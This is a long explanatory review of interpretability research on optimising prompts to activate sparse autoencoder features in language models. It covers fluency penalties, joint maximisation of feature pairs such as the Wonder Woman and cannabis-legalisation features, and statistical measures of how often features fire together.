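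GCG's heavy losses are weaker evidence about fluency than they seem. Only 124 of its 306 outputs fell inside the window, against 754 of 838 for EPO, so the rules removed most of its attempts before the comparison. With every output counted, GCG's prompts still activated the feature less, averaging 2.2 times its highest corpus activation against 3.3 times for EPO's. But GCG kept one prompt at a time in this test, while EPO kept eight. GCG beat EPO in the comparison by Cardoso and colleagues, where it had six independent attempts, so search budget could account for much of the difference.

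The choice of target also mattered. In a separate test, Graham and colleagues optimised and scored the average activation over the whole prompt instead of its peak, and within the same window GCG beat plain EPO on 68 per cent of features.

Some of the fluent prompts improved on existing descriptions of features. Neuronpedia's description of one feature misled GPT-4o into writing prompts that activated it only weakly, while the EPO methods found that it fires mostly on the number "1". Another feature's top corpus examples were about recent celebrities, and the optimised prompts activated it more strongly by naming famous people from the past. But the fluency penalty can't guarantee an informative prompt. In the story task, EPO inserted the target word into the sentence in 8 of 20 sampled cases.

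### The case that fluency adds little

Cardoso and colleagues argue that feature visualisation took its fluency requirement from research on adversarial prompts, where fluent text helps attackers get past filters that block gibberish. Researchers studying an SAE feature face no such filter. Attackers also target the model's behaviour, which a strange prompt can change in many ways, whereas a search on a feature specifies exactly which internal quantity should rise. Cardoso and colleagues therefore see less need for an extra constraint to keep the search on target.

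They considered whether a fluency penalty might still help, either by steering the search away from gibberish where it gets stuck at a low activation or by making the final prompts easier to interpret.

To test how the penalty affects the search, they reran GCG on 50 features from later layers of Gemma 2 2B, chosen to include many that had been difficult for GCG to activate. They added a constant penalty with λ set to 0.3, 1, 3 or 9. Higher values lowered the activations across the whole set, so the penalty did not help the search when it got stuck.

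Three raters, one of them an author of the paper, judged the interpretability of prompts for the same 50 features plus ten on which the search had beaten the strongest corpus example. For each feature, the raters saw an explanation, the top corpus examples and, in random order, one prompt each from plain GCG, GCG with λ at 1, and ADAPT. They gave a 1 if they could find no pattern, a 3 if the pattern made sense only with the explanation, and a 5 if it was obvious and matched the examples. Their agreement was moderate, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.65, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance.

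The penalty made no significant difference to the interpretability ratings. Raters tended to find plain GCG prompts more interpretable when the prompts activated their features more strongly, with a correlation of 0.645. Nearly all prompts that exceeded the corpus maximum were easy to interpret, but the relationship was looser for weaker prompts. ADAPT's prompts got clearly higher ratings than either version of GCG.

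The finding about activation is the stronger of the two. A penalty weight of 1 may have been too small to change the text much, because λ has to be set relative to the size of the activations. Thompson and colleagues say their settings suit a target on roughly the same scale as cross-entropy, and their "example" neuron peaks at about 10. Features in the later layers of Gemma 2 2B can peak far higher. Suppose a feature peaks at 150, a garbled prompt has a cross-entropy of 12 and a fluent one has 4. With λ at 1, the garbled prompt's penalty is only 8 units larger, about 5 per cent of the peak. With λ at 9, it is 72 units larger, which would distort the search badly. Scaling the penalty to each feature's own peak would be a fairer test.

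The raters also had the explanation in front of them, so they were judging whether they could recognise a known pattern, which is fairly easy. A researcher with an unlabelled feature has to discover the pattern, and a readable prompt might help more with that.

ADAPT itself includes a fluency penalty, but one that arrives late. Its weight in round t is

λ_t = λ_max / (1 + exp(−s(t − t_mid)))

where λ_max is the final weight, which Cardoso and colleagues set to 3, t_mid is the round in which the weight rises fastest, and s controls how suddenly it rises. Suppose t_mid is 15 and s is 0.5 in a run of 25 rounds. The weight is then almost zero in round 1, 0.2 in round 10, 1.5 in round 15 and nearly 3 at the end. The user can also set a threshold, and prompts with a cross-entropy below it pay nothing.

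The schedule is a compromise between the two positions. Early rounds can go through nonsense prompts to reach a strong activation, and later rounds favour the more readable of the strong prompts. ADAPT still returns the prompt with the highest raw activation in its final population, so the penalty affects which prompts survive but not the final choice among them. The researchers point out that their results with a constant penalty don't directly apply to a late one. The ratings don't show that the late penalty works either, because ADAPT differs from GCG in several other ways, including a much better starting point.

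Natural text seems to help in that earlier role. When Cardoso and colleagues started GCG from model-written text instead of random tokens, it reached a higher activation in 62 per cent of comparisons. ADAPT and the version by Shabalin and colleagues also use the model's predictions to propose tokens. A search can therefore use plausible language without reaching a lower activation.

### What an unnatural prompt proves

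Even a garbled prompt that brought both features close to their corpus peaks on one token would show that the model can produce an activation vector with both strongly active, so the geometry allows the combination. But fluency matters for whether the prompt activates the features through the properties their labels describe, because a search free to use any string may find one that works for an unrelated reason.

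If a search with a strong fluency penalty finds nothing, the reason may be that every prompt containing both properties is unpredictable. Any such penalty would be large for "Wonder-weed", for example.

Small changes to a prompt can show that a feature is only loosely tied to its label. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) collected features that fire much more on step-by-step reasoning than on other text, then inserted a few of the tokens most associated with each feature into non-reasoning text. Across 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset, between 45 and 90 per cent of these features responded. For the rest, a language model wrote non-reasoning text that activated them, and paraphrases of real reasoning that kept the meaning but suppressed them.

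An unnatural prompt can show more accurately than a fluent one what a feature detects. If a search for a prompt that activates a supposed reasoning feature returned a jumble of words like "wait" and "but", a researcher might dismiss it as an exploit, even though the feature detects those words rather than reasoning. Fluent reasoning text would not reveal this, because it contains both the words and the reasoning.

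Other changes break the link in a more troubling way. Li, Srinivas and colleagues (2025) adapted GCG in *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders* to change a single token of a sentence or add one at the end. They took pairs of unrelated sentences and picked five features that were strongly active on one and inactive on the other. In their main test, on Gemma 2 9B, they could switch on more than 60 per cent of the chosen features and switch off about 90 per cent. Simple classifiers trained on the model's own activations still detected the sentence's general character, such as whether a request was harmful, almost as often as before.

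Those classifiers check one broad property per dataset, so they can't show that the full meaning was preserved. The test also counted a feature as switched on if its activation rose above zero at all, a much lower bar than strong activation. None of the chosen features switched on or off when GPT-4.1-mini instead replaced one word with a synonym, so it took a deliberate search to flip them. The synonyms did reduce the overlap between the sets of most active features by about 30 per cent.

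Even ordinary additions can turn features off. Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026), in *Beyond a Bag of Features*, placed nouns in the sentence "This is a …" and added up to five compatible adjectives before each one. A yellow shovel is still a shovel, so most features active on the noun should have stayed active. Typically between 20 and 60 per cent of them switched off, and the share rose with the number of adjectives. In a small Gemma 3 model, about 80 per cent of the lost features that had been active in earlier layers had encoder outputs close to zero on the noun, and few had strongly negative ones. Most were therefore just short of firing, so a joint search has a better chance of activating them than if they had been actively suppressed.

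Fluent text on the right subject can also fail to activate a feature. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) gave GPT-4.1-mini a feature's activating examples, asked it for ten similar texts and counted how many activated the feature. Most of the features they tested in a Gemma 2 2B SAE with about a million features scored well. But of 1,347 features with clear labels, 82 activated on half or fewer of the new texts, and 23 of those activated on a fifth or fewer. Human raters judged 79 per cent of 62 texts that had failed to activate their feature indistinguishable from the real examples, compared with 83 per cent for real examples rated under the same conditions.

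Average sensitivity fell as SAEs got wider. The study left out rare features and those that didn't fire on shortened versions of their own examples. This removed 79 per cent of features at the largest size, so the study didn't measure how common low sensitivity is among the excluded features. Low sensitivity makes a sensible sentence on both subjects a weak test for a pair of features. If one feature doesn't fire, the sentence may match its label and still lack whatever the feature responds to.

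## The attempts to maximise two features together

Researchers tried joint maximisation on image models first. In *Feature Visualization*, Olah and colleagues generated images that activated two GoogLeNet neurons at once, to see how the neurons interact. They scored each image by a weighted average of the two activations. Shifting the weight from one neuron to the other gave a series of images that gradually changed from one pattern to the other. They kept the activity in earlier layers similar across the series and let the images share part of their representation, so that neighbouring images would line up. They also added a neuron for black-and-white pictures to one for mosaics, which gave a black-and-white mosaic. The researchers considered this barely a start on understanding how neurons interact, because a real image involves hundreds of directions.

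Text allows less blending because the position where a search measures the two activations holds a single token from a fixed list. Both patterns have to come from that token or the ones before it.

### Wonder Woman and legal cannabis

Shabalin and colleagues tried to activate two SAE features together in GPT-2 Small. They took both from layer 10 of the model's twelve layers, using one of the SAEs that accompany Bloom's *Open Source Sparse Autoencoders for all Residual Stream Layers of GPT2-Small* (2024). They picked feature 234 arbitrarily, because its digits are consecutive. It seems to fire on text about legalisation and decriminalisation. The other feature, 17165, fires on Wonder Woman.

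Feature 234 was easy to activate alone. On the first try, EPO produced a mostly readable prompt that activated it more strongly than anything in the corpus.

Maximising the two features together was much harder. The search failed until Shabalin and colleagues made the fluency penalty very weak. It then found a prompt on which both features were high, though still below their maxima. The researchers also spent a few minutes writing prompts by hand but never got both features to fire on the same token. For example, their "Wonder-weed" prompt activated one feature on each half of the word.

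According to the summary of the same write-up, the method can find examples that highly activate two features at once, but the discussion describes these two features as distinct enough to make it difficult to activate both on the token "Wonder". Both statements fit the result. The search found a prompt that strongly activated both features, but only with almost no pressure towards readable text and without reaching either feature's peak. This partial success doesn't show that activating the two together is impossible.

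The handwritten attempts are the weakest evidence that the two features are hard to activate together, because a few minutes covers perhaps a few dozen prompts and a person can only guess from the features' labels. The failure with a normal fluency penalty is also weak evidence, since the penalty may have ruled out every suitable prompt. The most informative result is that the features stayed below their corpus maxima when the search targeted both. Feature 234 passed its maximum when the search targeted it alone, so having to activate the Wonder Woman feature as well seems to have limited how strongly feature 234 activated, unless the joint search was simply weaker.

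Nothing in the SAE's design prevents the two features from being active together. Bloom reports an average of about 54 active features per token at layer 10, and the encoder computes each one independently. A TopK SAE, by contrast, keeps only the k largest activations, so one feature can displace another. If two features in this SAE can't both be high, the reason must be their encoder directions and the vectors that GPT-2 can produce.

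### Turning two activations into one score

A search ranks prompts by a single number, so a joint search needs a formula that combines two activations. Shabalin and colleagues tried the sum, the minimum and the maximum before settling on an L0.1 norm. Leaving out an adjustment described below, the norm of two activations a and b is

S(a, b) = (a^0.1 + b^0.1)^10

If both activations are 5, each term is about 1.175, their sum is about 2.349, and the tenth power of that sum is 5,120. If the activations are 10 and 0, the second term is 0 and the score is only 10. The table compares the four formulas on some possible outcomes.

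| Activations (a, b) | Sum | Maximum | Minimum | L0.1 norm (approximate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (5, 5) | 10 | 5 | 5 | 5,120 |
| (9, 1) | 10 | 9 | 1 | 3,260 |
| (10, 0) | 10 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| (20, 1) | 21 | 20 | 1 | 5,120 |

The sum gives the first three outcomes the same score. Pushing one feature up is usually easier than balancing two, so a search that maximises the sum tends to end with one feature high and the other inactive. The maximum is worse because it gives (10, 0) twice the score of (5, 5).

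The minimum ranks the first three outcomes sensibly, but it makes the search harder. Only the weaker feature affects the score, so a token swap that takes the activations from (5, 5) to (8, 5) brings no gain, and one that takes them to (12, 4.9) lowers the score. A greedy search would discard both prompts, although either could be a useful step towards a better one. The gradient also carries information only about the weaker feature. Shabalin and colleagues wanted a formula in which the two activations trade off smoothly and neither dominates.

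The L0.1 norm provides this because raising activations to the power 0.1 brings large and small values closer together. An activation of 1 contributes 1 to the total inside the brackets, and an activation of 10 contributes 1.26. Most of the gain therefore comes from getting both features to fire at all. Raising b from 0 to 0.1 while a stays at 10 lifts the score from 10 to about 1,330.

Once both features are active, the norm behaves much like the product of the two activations. Doubling one and halving the other leaves the score almost unchanged, so (20, 1) scores as well as (5, 5). The norm prevents a search from dropping one feature, but it doesn't require the two to be equally strong. Cardoso and colleagues, who adopted the norm, nevertheless say that it encourages balanced activation.

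The same property helps when features have different scales. Suppose one feature peaks at 150 and the other at 15. A prompt that activates each at half its peak gives (75, 7.5). Compared with that prompt, the sum is higher for (150, 0), where the second feature is inactive, and the minimum is higher for (15, 15), where the first feature reaches only a tenth of its peak. The L0.1 norm is highest for the half-and-half prompt, at about 25,900, against 15,360 for (15, 15) and 150 for (150, 0).

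The full formula that Shabalin and colleagues used has two further parts:

S(a, b) = (max(0, a + c)^0.1 + max(0, b + c)^0.1)^10

The constant offset c gives the search some guidance while a feature is still inactive. If b is −0.5, the second term and its gradient are both zero without the offset. With an offset of 1, the term is 0.5^0.1, and a swap that raises b to −0.3 improves the score. The offset also softens the jump at zero. When c is 1, (10, 0) scores about 3,650 and (5, 5) about 6,140, so the balanced prompt still scores higher, but by much less than without the offset.

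The other addition replaces negative values with zero, so that a strongly negative value for one feature doesn't rule out an otherwise promising prompt. With an offset of 1 as well, a prompt at (10, −20) scores the same as one at (10, −1), so the search can keep it and improve the second feature later.

The norm also weakens the fluency penalty. When two activations are equal, their norm is 1,024 times either one, so two activations of 5 score 5,120 before the penalty. Shabalin and colleagues used fluency weights of up to 20 for single features. At a weight of 20, a prompt whose cross-entropy is 8 higher than another's loses an extra 160 points. That would outweigh a single activation of 5, but it is only about 3 per cent of 5,120. Unless the code divides the norm back down, a weight that is ordinary for one feature has almost no effect on a pair.

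### Which activation the search raised

The values a and b could be the SAE's own activations or a related quantity. On Gemma 1 2B, Shabalin and colleagues used the dot product with the decoder direction, which puts every feature on the same scale and makes the settings easier to tune. They don't specify which quantity they used for the GPT-2 pair.

The offset in the formula was added partly to give negative activations a gradient, but the SAE's own activations are never negative. The search must therefore have raised either the encoder's output before the ReLU or the dot product with the decoder direction.

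If the score was the encoder's output, a high value means the feature fired strongly. If it was the dot product, the feature may have fired less strongly despite a high score, because Bloom trained these SAEs with separate encoder and decoder weights. The claim that both activations were high is most reliable if Shabalin and colleagues ran the finished prompt through the SAE and recorded the actual activations. They seem to have done so, because they compared the activations with the features' maxima, which came from running a corpus through the model.

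### The pairs that ADAPT activated

Cardoso and colleagues ran the second experiment as a short demonstration that ADAPT can handle other objectives. They describe the earlier work as a study of Gemma 2 2B, but the Wonder Woman pair came from GPT-2 Small. The two experiments used different models, SAEs, features and search methods, so the second is not a repeat of the first.

They used Gemma 2 2B and an SAE with about 16,000 features on layer 25, the last of the model's 26. Later layers had been harder to search with plain GCG. Of the four features they chose, two are local. Feature 2738 responds to words like "bit" and "little", and feature 1264 responds to "syn" and its spelling variants. The other two stay active over a wide context. Feature 823 responds to the Marvel superhero films, and feature 154 responds to magnets and their properties.

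| Pair | Type | Optimised prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 823 (Marvel) and 2738 ("bit") | Wide and local | nearby Avenger/avenulla Rd Avengers is bits |
| 154 (magnets) and 1264 ("syn") | Wide and local | ul magnetism currently ( determinediuminium, syn |
| 823 (Marvel) and 154 (magnets) | Wide and wide | times aanki Stark magnet first unveiled as the |

ADAPT normally measures activation on the last token, and the prompts make sense if it did so here. The first prompt mentions the Avengers and ends with the token "bits", where the Marvel feature can stay active because of the earlier words. The second prompt likewise has a passage about magnetism followed, presumably, by "syn".

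The third prompt needs no special token at the end. Cardoso and colleagues single out its phrase "Stark magnet", which joins the two subjects through Tony Stark, the hero of the Iron Man films. The prompt ends in "the", a word unrelated to either subject, so if they measured the activations on the last token, both features were active on that word.

Cardoso and colleagues used a different scoring formula from the earlier one, applying the L0.1 norm to the SAE's own activations with no offset. This avoided any confusion between the encoder and the decoder but gave the search less guidance. While one feature is inactive, the score is just the other feature's activation, and the gradient doesn't indicate how to activate the inactive one. The search has to find by chance a prompt that activates both, but such a prompt scores so much higher that the search almost certainly keeps it. For example,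 a prompt with activations of 40 and 0 scores 40, while one with activations of 5 and 5 scores 5,120.

ADAPT has a fair chance of finding a prompt that activates both features when one of them is wide, because any text on the right subject will activate the wide feature and the search then only has to find one suitable token for the other. When both features are local, the search has much less to guide it and could fail even if a suitable prompt existed.

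Cardoso and colleagues report success with pairs of one local and one wide feature, although their third example combines two wide ones. They also found that some pairs could not be optimised, but they don't name them or say how many pairs they tried. They describe the three prompts as successful without giving activation values, so it isn't clear how close each feature came to its corpus maximum. A prompt that brings both features to nine tenths of their peaks and one that brings them to a third would both count as activating the pair, but the first would be much stronger evidence that the two features can be high together.

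### The case that some pairs exclude each other

Shabalin and colleagues attribute the difficulty to their two features being distinct. Cardoso and colleagues' explanation is that two features can represent mutually exclusive patterns, and that two highly local features might not be able to reach high activations on the same token.

The way a transformer works supports the argument about local features. Attention can carry information about a token to every later position. If a feature fires on "syn" but not on the tokens after it, it doesn't respond to that carried-over information, or at least not strongly. It responds to "syn" being the current token. Activating a second feature of this kind, for a different token, at the same position would require that position to hold two tokens at once.

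Features 1264 and 2738 are a pair of this kind. One needs "syn" or a variant of it, the other needs something like "bit" or "little", and the last position can hold only one token. Writing "syn bit" activates the features one after the other, as happened with "Wonder-weed". The four features in the ADAPT trial form six pairs, and only this one has two local features. Cardoso and colleagues give no result for it.

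The Wonder Woman pair fits the same account. The handwritten prompt mentions the legalisation of cannabis just before "Wonder-weed", but feature 234 did not fire on "Wonder-". It would have fired there if it stayed high throughout passages about legalisation. At least in this prompt, then, feature 234 behaved like a local feature, as did the Wonder Woman feature, which fired on "Wonder-" but not on "weed".

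This experiment and the one on the third ADAPT pair both combined a superhero subject with an apparently unrelated one, cannabis law in one case and magnets in the other. The pair with two wide features gave a short and fairly readable prompt, while the pair that behaved locally was difficult to maximise. However, Marvel and magnets are not completely unrelated, since Tony Stark wears an electromagnet in his chest in the first Iron Man film. The two experiments also differed in nearly every other respect, so locality is only one possible explanation for the different results.

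The ease of activating feature 234 alone also supports the two groups' reading. If a search fails on a single feature, the method may just be bad at reaching that feature. Here, the method reached feature 234 on the first attempt and had difficulty only when it also had to reach another feature. A general weakness of EPO on GPT-2 would not explain this contrast, although there is no comparable result for the Wonder Woman feature and the searches may have had different settings.

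Bloom notes that the L1 penalty in SAE training, which grows with total feature activation, discourages features from firing together. Suppose that two subjects often appear together, and that the model's activation vector then contains 3 units along one direction and 4 along another at right angles to it. Two separate features would have a total activation of 3 + 4 = 7, while a single feature pointing along the combined vector would have an activation of only 5. Frequent combinations are therefore likely to get features of their own, which could leave the original two inactive where a person would expect both to fire.

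Wonder Woman campaigning for cannabis is presumably too rare to have its own feature, so if GPT-2 strongly represented both subjects on one token, the SAE could hardly avoid activating both features. If the two features can't reach their peaks together, that would then mean GPT-2 itself doesn't represent both subjects at full strength on a single token. This is probably the best version of the claim that the two features are separate, because it applies to GPT-2 as well as the SAE.

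### Where the argument stops short

Two features can be distinct without excluding each other. ADAPT found a prompt that activates both the Marvel feature and the magnets feature, although their labels are quite different. Two unrelated subjects, such as a superhero and drug laws, are in some ways easier to combine in a sentence than related ones such as singular and plural, which can't both apply to the same word.

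Two local features can still be active together, because locality measures how briefly a feature fires, not which tokens it fires on. For example, Google DeepMind's idiom feature fires on the single word "nail", but only because of the words around it. A local feature for tools and hardware could plausibly fire on the same "nail". Two features are much more likely to exclude each other when each fires on only one or two specific tokens and those tokens are different.

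The diversity score that Cardoso and colleagues calculated comes close to measuring this, since it counts the different tokens on which a feature peaks. Two features with high locality and low diversity that peak on different tokens should be nearly impossible to activate together, while two with high locality and high diversity might be only moderately hard to combine. Cardoso and colleagues mention only locality when they discuss pairs, so a failed pair they don't identify could be of either kind.

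A feature's label can also be too narrow. The claim that no token can be both "syn" and "bit" depends on the two features responding only to those words. The GPT-2 search had almost no fluency penalty, so it could use odd fragments that fit neither label, which may explain how it did better than the people writing prompts by hand.

### Mapping the limits of a pair

*Optimizing For Possible Feature Combinations in Discriminative Vision Models* (Hamblin, Alvarez and Konkle, 2024) gives a better idea of what a proper test would involve. The researchers searched for images that activated pairs of neurons in InceptionV1 (also called GoogLeNet). They wanted to distinguish combinations that the network cannot produce from those that photographs merely happen not to contain. As an extreme case, they imagine a network that computes "pointy" as x and "rounded" as −x, so that no image could activate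 both.

They first optimised an image for each neuron alone and used the activation it reached as that neuron's scale. This is a fairer standard than a corpus maximum, since the single and joint results come from the same kind of search. They then searched for images that would activate the two neurons in 60 proportions, spaced evenly around a circle. The proportions included both neurons high, one high and the other at zero, and one high and the other negative. They repeated each search from five random starting points.

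Their score is the product of two terms. The first is the dot product of the two activations with the target proportion, which grows with the strength of the activations. The second is the cosine of the angle between them, raised to the fourth power, which falls quickly as the activations move away from the target proportion. If the target is an equal mix, activations of (0.5, 0.5) and (1, 0) have the same dot product, about 0.71, but their cosines are 1 and about 0.71, so their scores are about 0.71 and 0.18. Like the L0.1 norm, this score keeps a search from activating only one neuron, but it also lets the researchers target any proportion.

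One pair of neurons came close to being mutually exclusive. The two respond to striped patterns in opposite orientations, and their activations on photographs had the strongest negative correlation of any pair in their layer. The search could reach the other combinations but had great difficulty making both neurons positive. Hamblin and colleagues point out that this combination is the only one in which both signals would pass through the network's next step, which sets negative values to zero. They suggest that the network has learned to prevent it because it would cause errors later.

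Although other pairs also had negative correlations on photographs, the search could activate both neurons. Two further pairs had zero correlation but behaved differently from each other. In one, each neuron's activation could rise only if the other's fell proportionally, so an equal mix activated each to about half its maximum. In the other, both neurons could come near their maxima together. A pair's correlation on photographs therefore did not determine how strongly the search could activate both neurons together.

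This supports the view that some patterns really do exclude each other, but it also makes one unsuccessful search weaker evidence that they do. Shabalin and colleagues found both features high and neither at its maximum. A linear trade-off would produce that result, but so would a search that stopped too early on two features that combine freely. Searching for the two features in many different proportions could separate these explanations, because a true trade-off should give a consistent boundary, while an unreliable search should give scattered results that improve with more attempts.

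The comparison with SAE features is limited because Hamblin and colleagues studied neurons and show only a few pairs. Their search could also change an image smoothly, so its failure to reach a region is better evidence of a real barrier than the same failure would be in a search over tokens.

### Four named pairs

The two experiments on SAE features name four pairs, one in GPT-2 Small and three in Gemma 2 2B. The search found a prompt for each pair, though the GPT-2 prompt fell short of the features' maxima. Neither group names a pair for which a search without a fluency penalty found nothing. The evidence for complete failure is a general remark by Cardoso and colleagues that not every pair works.

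They have already measured locality and diversity for the features from which they drew their main sample, so they could test their explanation on pairs chosen at random from those features instead of pairs chosen for interest. They could run 100 pairs with two local features, 100 with two wide features and 100 with one of each, and record the activation ratios of both features every time. At their reported speed of about 80 seconds per search, the 300 pairs would take one processor under seven hours.

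## How often features fire together in ordinary text

The joint searches cover four named pairs, whereas a corpus count covers every pair in a dictionary. A count also shows how often two features fire together in ordinary text, a baseline that a search lacks. Clarke and colleagues made such counts for GPT-2 Small and Gemma 2 2B. For layer 8 of GPT-2 Small they had seven SAEs, with widths (numbers of features) that double from 768 to 49,152, so they could compare coarse and fine divisions of the same activations. For Gemma 2 2B they used SAEs that Google had released. With these, they ignored special tokens such as the marker that opens every text, because so many features fire together on that marker that it distorted the results.

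### Observed and expected meetings

If two features fire independently, the chance that both fire on a given token is the product of their separate rates:

p(i and j) = p(i) × p(j)

Suppose two features each fire on 1 per cent of a sample of 2,048,000 tokens, the number Clarke and colleagues used for GPT-2 Small. Each feature fires on 20,480 tokens, and the two would fire together on about 205 of them by chance. If they actually fire together on 2,000 tokens, that is almost ten times as often as chance predicts, but each still fires without the other on about 90 per cent of its tokens.

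A few features fire on a great many tokens and therefore meet almost everything. To keep them from dominating, Clarke and colleagues scored each pair by its Jaccard similarity, which is the number of tokens where both features fire divided by the number where at least one does:

J = N_ij / (N_i + N_j − N_ij)

For the pair in the example, this is 2,000 / (20,480 + 20,480 − 2,000), or about 0.05. It would be about 0.005 if the two features fired together at the chance rate, and 1 if they always fired together.

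Jaccard similarity is always low when one feature is much more common than the other. Suppose one feature fires on 1 per cent of tokens, and another fires on half of all tokens, including every token where the first fires. Their Jaccard similarity is only 0.02. The score can therefore miss a parent and child, such as "starts with S" and "short", the example in *A is for Absorption* (2024).

### Most features have no strong partner

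The observed counts spread much more widely than independence predicts. Many pairs fired together far less often than expected by chance, and some did so more often. Pairs with such an excess became less common as the SAEs grew wider. *Features that Fire Together Wire Together*, a talk on the same subject, reports that the excess persists even in large SAEs and probably declines because of feature splitting, in which several narrow features of a wide SAE replace one broad feature of a smaller SAE.

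The raw rate of joint firing also falls with width, mostly because a wider SAE has more possible pairs of features. If exactly k of an SAE's p features are active on every token, the average pair fires together on a fraction k(k − 1) / p(p − 1) of tokens. With 30 active features, the average pair would fire together about 3,000 times in 2,048,000 tokens if the SAE had 768 features, and less than once if it had 49,152. *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction* (Costa and Tolooshams, 2026) reports that SAEs for the language model Pythia-160M follow this formula closely once features that never fire are left out. Comparing the observed rate with the expected rate is therefore more informative than using the raw rate alone.

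Clarke and colleagues then grouped the features by treating them as points in a network and linking each pair with a strength equal to its Jaccard similarity. Weak links connected a very large number of features, so the researchers raised the minimum strength until no connected group had more than 200 members. This left many features with no links and the others in clusters. The average cluster size was smaller in wider SAEs.

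They describe most features as independent, but this means the features have no strong link, not that they fire together exactly as often as chance predicts. The many pairs that fire together less often than chance also count as having no link, because Jaccard similarity is close to zero both for them and for pairs of rare, unrelated features. The limit of 200 also affects comparisons between SAE widths. A group of 200 is 26 per cent of the features in the smallest SAE and 0.4 per cent in the largest, so some of the decline in the share of features that belong to clusters may come from the method.

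### When joint firing has its own meaning

Some clusters consist of features whose combination has a meaning that neither has alone. In layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, the cluster that contains the "some of" and "all of" features fires on the word "of". A feature for "one of" is active throughout, and the others modify it:

| Features active besides "one of" | Typical phrase |
|---|---|
| "some of" | some of the youngsters |
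| "all of" | all of them |
| "some of" and "all of" | most of the state's power grid |
| "one of" a stated number, and "all of" | each of the four datasets |

Clarke and colleagues call this composition. It depends partly on the SAE. Another SAE for the same layer, with an average of 22 active features instead of about 80, had a similar cluster with much more distinct categories.

Features that fire together can also be misread when viewed alone. Layer 0 of GPT-2 Small has a cluster of eight features for days of the week. Seven of them each fire on one day. The eighth looks like a second Tuesday feature by itself, but it fires alongside any of the other seven when the day's token has no space in front of it. Its top examples would mislead a researcher choosing pairs for a joint search.

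Other clusters seem to reflect ambiguity. In layer 8 of GPT-2 Small, five features fire mainly on the word "how". They distinguish its use in questions ("How did you guys meet?"), for degree ("how difficult this issue is") and for manner ("how doctors can ethically"). In clear cases, one or two features account for most of the activation. On phrases such as "how I train you", which could belong to a question or a statement, the activation is split between features. Clarke and colleagues suggest that the split may represent the model's uncertainty about the meaning. The activations fit that account, but a direct test would check whether GPT-2 also predicts the next words less confidently when the features are similarly active.

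A similar cluster in Gemma 2 2B fires on possessives and separates named people, generic people such as "the sellers", and objects. As the activation of the named-people feature rises, that of the generic-people feature falls roughly linearly. If this held for every input, both features could be active at half strength on the same token but could never peak together, even though a corpus count would show them firing together often.

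These examples don't show how common such clusters are. Clarke and colleagues searched by eye for interpretable cases, checked only clusters of five to seven features in Gemma 2 2B, and found that model's clusters less interpretable in general. Some clusters also lack an obvious member, because features can be closely related in meaning and direction but rarely fire together. One cluster in Gemma's first layer covers the number words from "two" to "ten", but the feature for "one" rarely fires with the others. When the researchers trained a probe to find the direction for number words, the feature for "one" matched it better than any other feature did.

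### Newer measures of co-activation

Later studies differ in how close together two features must fire. *The Geometry of Concepts* (Li, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) counted two features of Gemma 2 2B as co-occurring if both fired within the same block of 256 tokens, using up to four blocks from each of 50,000 documents. In 200,000 such blocks, two unrelated features that each fire at random on one token in a thousand would fire on the same token about 51 times, but in the same block about 10,000 times. Block counts therefore measure whether two features belong to the same kind of document. The clearest division in the paper was between features for code and mathematics and features for English prose. "Wonder-weed" would count as a co-occurrence of its two features under this measure, since both fire in one short prompt.

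*Domain-Filtered Knowledge Graphs from Sparse Autoencoder Features* (2026) counts which features occur together in a sentence, then in the paragraphs, subchapters and chapters of a textbook. A feature is present in a sentence if its strongest activation there exceeds a threshold set for that feature. These counts measure which ideas a textbook treats together, and are even further from showing whether one token can activate two features.

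Another group of studies stays with single tokens but changes the score. Levinson (2026), in *MetaSAEs*, uses the phi coefficient, the ordinary correlation between two yes-or-no variables, here whether each feature fires. With n tokens in total,

φ = (N_ij · n − N_i · N_j) / √(N_i (n − N_i) N_j (n − N_j))

The first term in the numerator reflects how often the features fire together, and the second reflects how often they would be expected to if they fired independently, so φ is zero when the two terms are equal. For the two features that each fire on 1 per cent of tokens and fire together 2,000 times, φ is about 0.09.

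Levinson calculated φ for all of the roughly 209 million pairs in a 20,480-feature SAE on GPT-2 Large, using 35 million tokens. The average absolute value of φ was 0.0023, which is small but well above the 0.00017 or less expected if features fired independently and every token were a separate draw. Levinson believes that many pairs have small correlations because features blend several meanings. With a training penalty meant to reduce this blending, the average fell by 7.5 per cent. However, the same average could come from many weakly related pairs or a few strongly related ones, and some of the correlation must come from subjects that appear in the same texts.

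The phi coefficient is also poor at detecting exclusion. If two features each fire on 1 per cent of tokens and never on the same token, φ is only −0.01. If each fires on 0.1 per cent, φ is −0.001, which is closer to zero than the average pair in Levinson's SAE. Two rare features that can never fire together therefore have almost the same φ as two unrelated features.

*Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving* (Gagvani, Namikas and colleagues, 2026) applies the same correlation to a model that plans a car's path from camera images. Linking features with a correlation above 0.35 produced four clusters, which matched the intended route (straight, left or right) in 98.3 per cent of scenes. This match is less surprising because the model receives the intended route as an input. The clusters also separated slow from fast driving in a straight line. Features count as firing together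 here when they fire in the same scene, so the clusters show which driving situations share features.

Two features can be correlated even if they have no direct connection. Suppose 10 per cent of tokens are computer code, and two features fire only on code, each on 5 per cent of code tokens, independently of the other. Each fires on 0.5 per cent of all tokens, so if they were independent across all tokens, they would fire together on about 51 of 2,048,000 tokens. They would instead fire together on about 512, only because both are limited to code.

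Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, address this with an Ising model, borrowed from the physics of magnets. Each feature has a value s of +1 if it fires and −1 if it doesn't, and the probability of a whole pattern of firing is

p(s) ∝ exp(Σ J_ij s_i s_j + Σ h_i s_i)

where the first sum runs over pairs of features. The number h_i accounts for how often feature i fires on its own, and the coupling J_ij accounts for what remains between features i and j after considering all the others. With a general code feature in the model, the coupling between the two code features in the example should be close to zero. A strongly negative coupling means that two features avoid each other beyond what their firing rates and the other features explain.

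The researchers tested five measures on nine features from an SAE for Llama 3.1 8B, three each for colours, days and temperature. The Ising couplings and the probability that one feature fires given that the other does separated the three subjects best. Neither the angle between decoder directions nor the correlation between activation strengths separated them. The test was small, and the researchers already knew the features were related. Still, of the five measures, negative couplings come closest to measuring the exclusion that a failed joint search might reveal.

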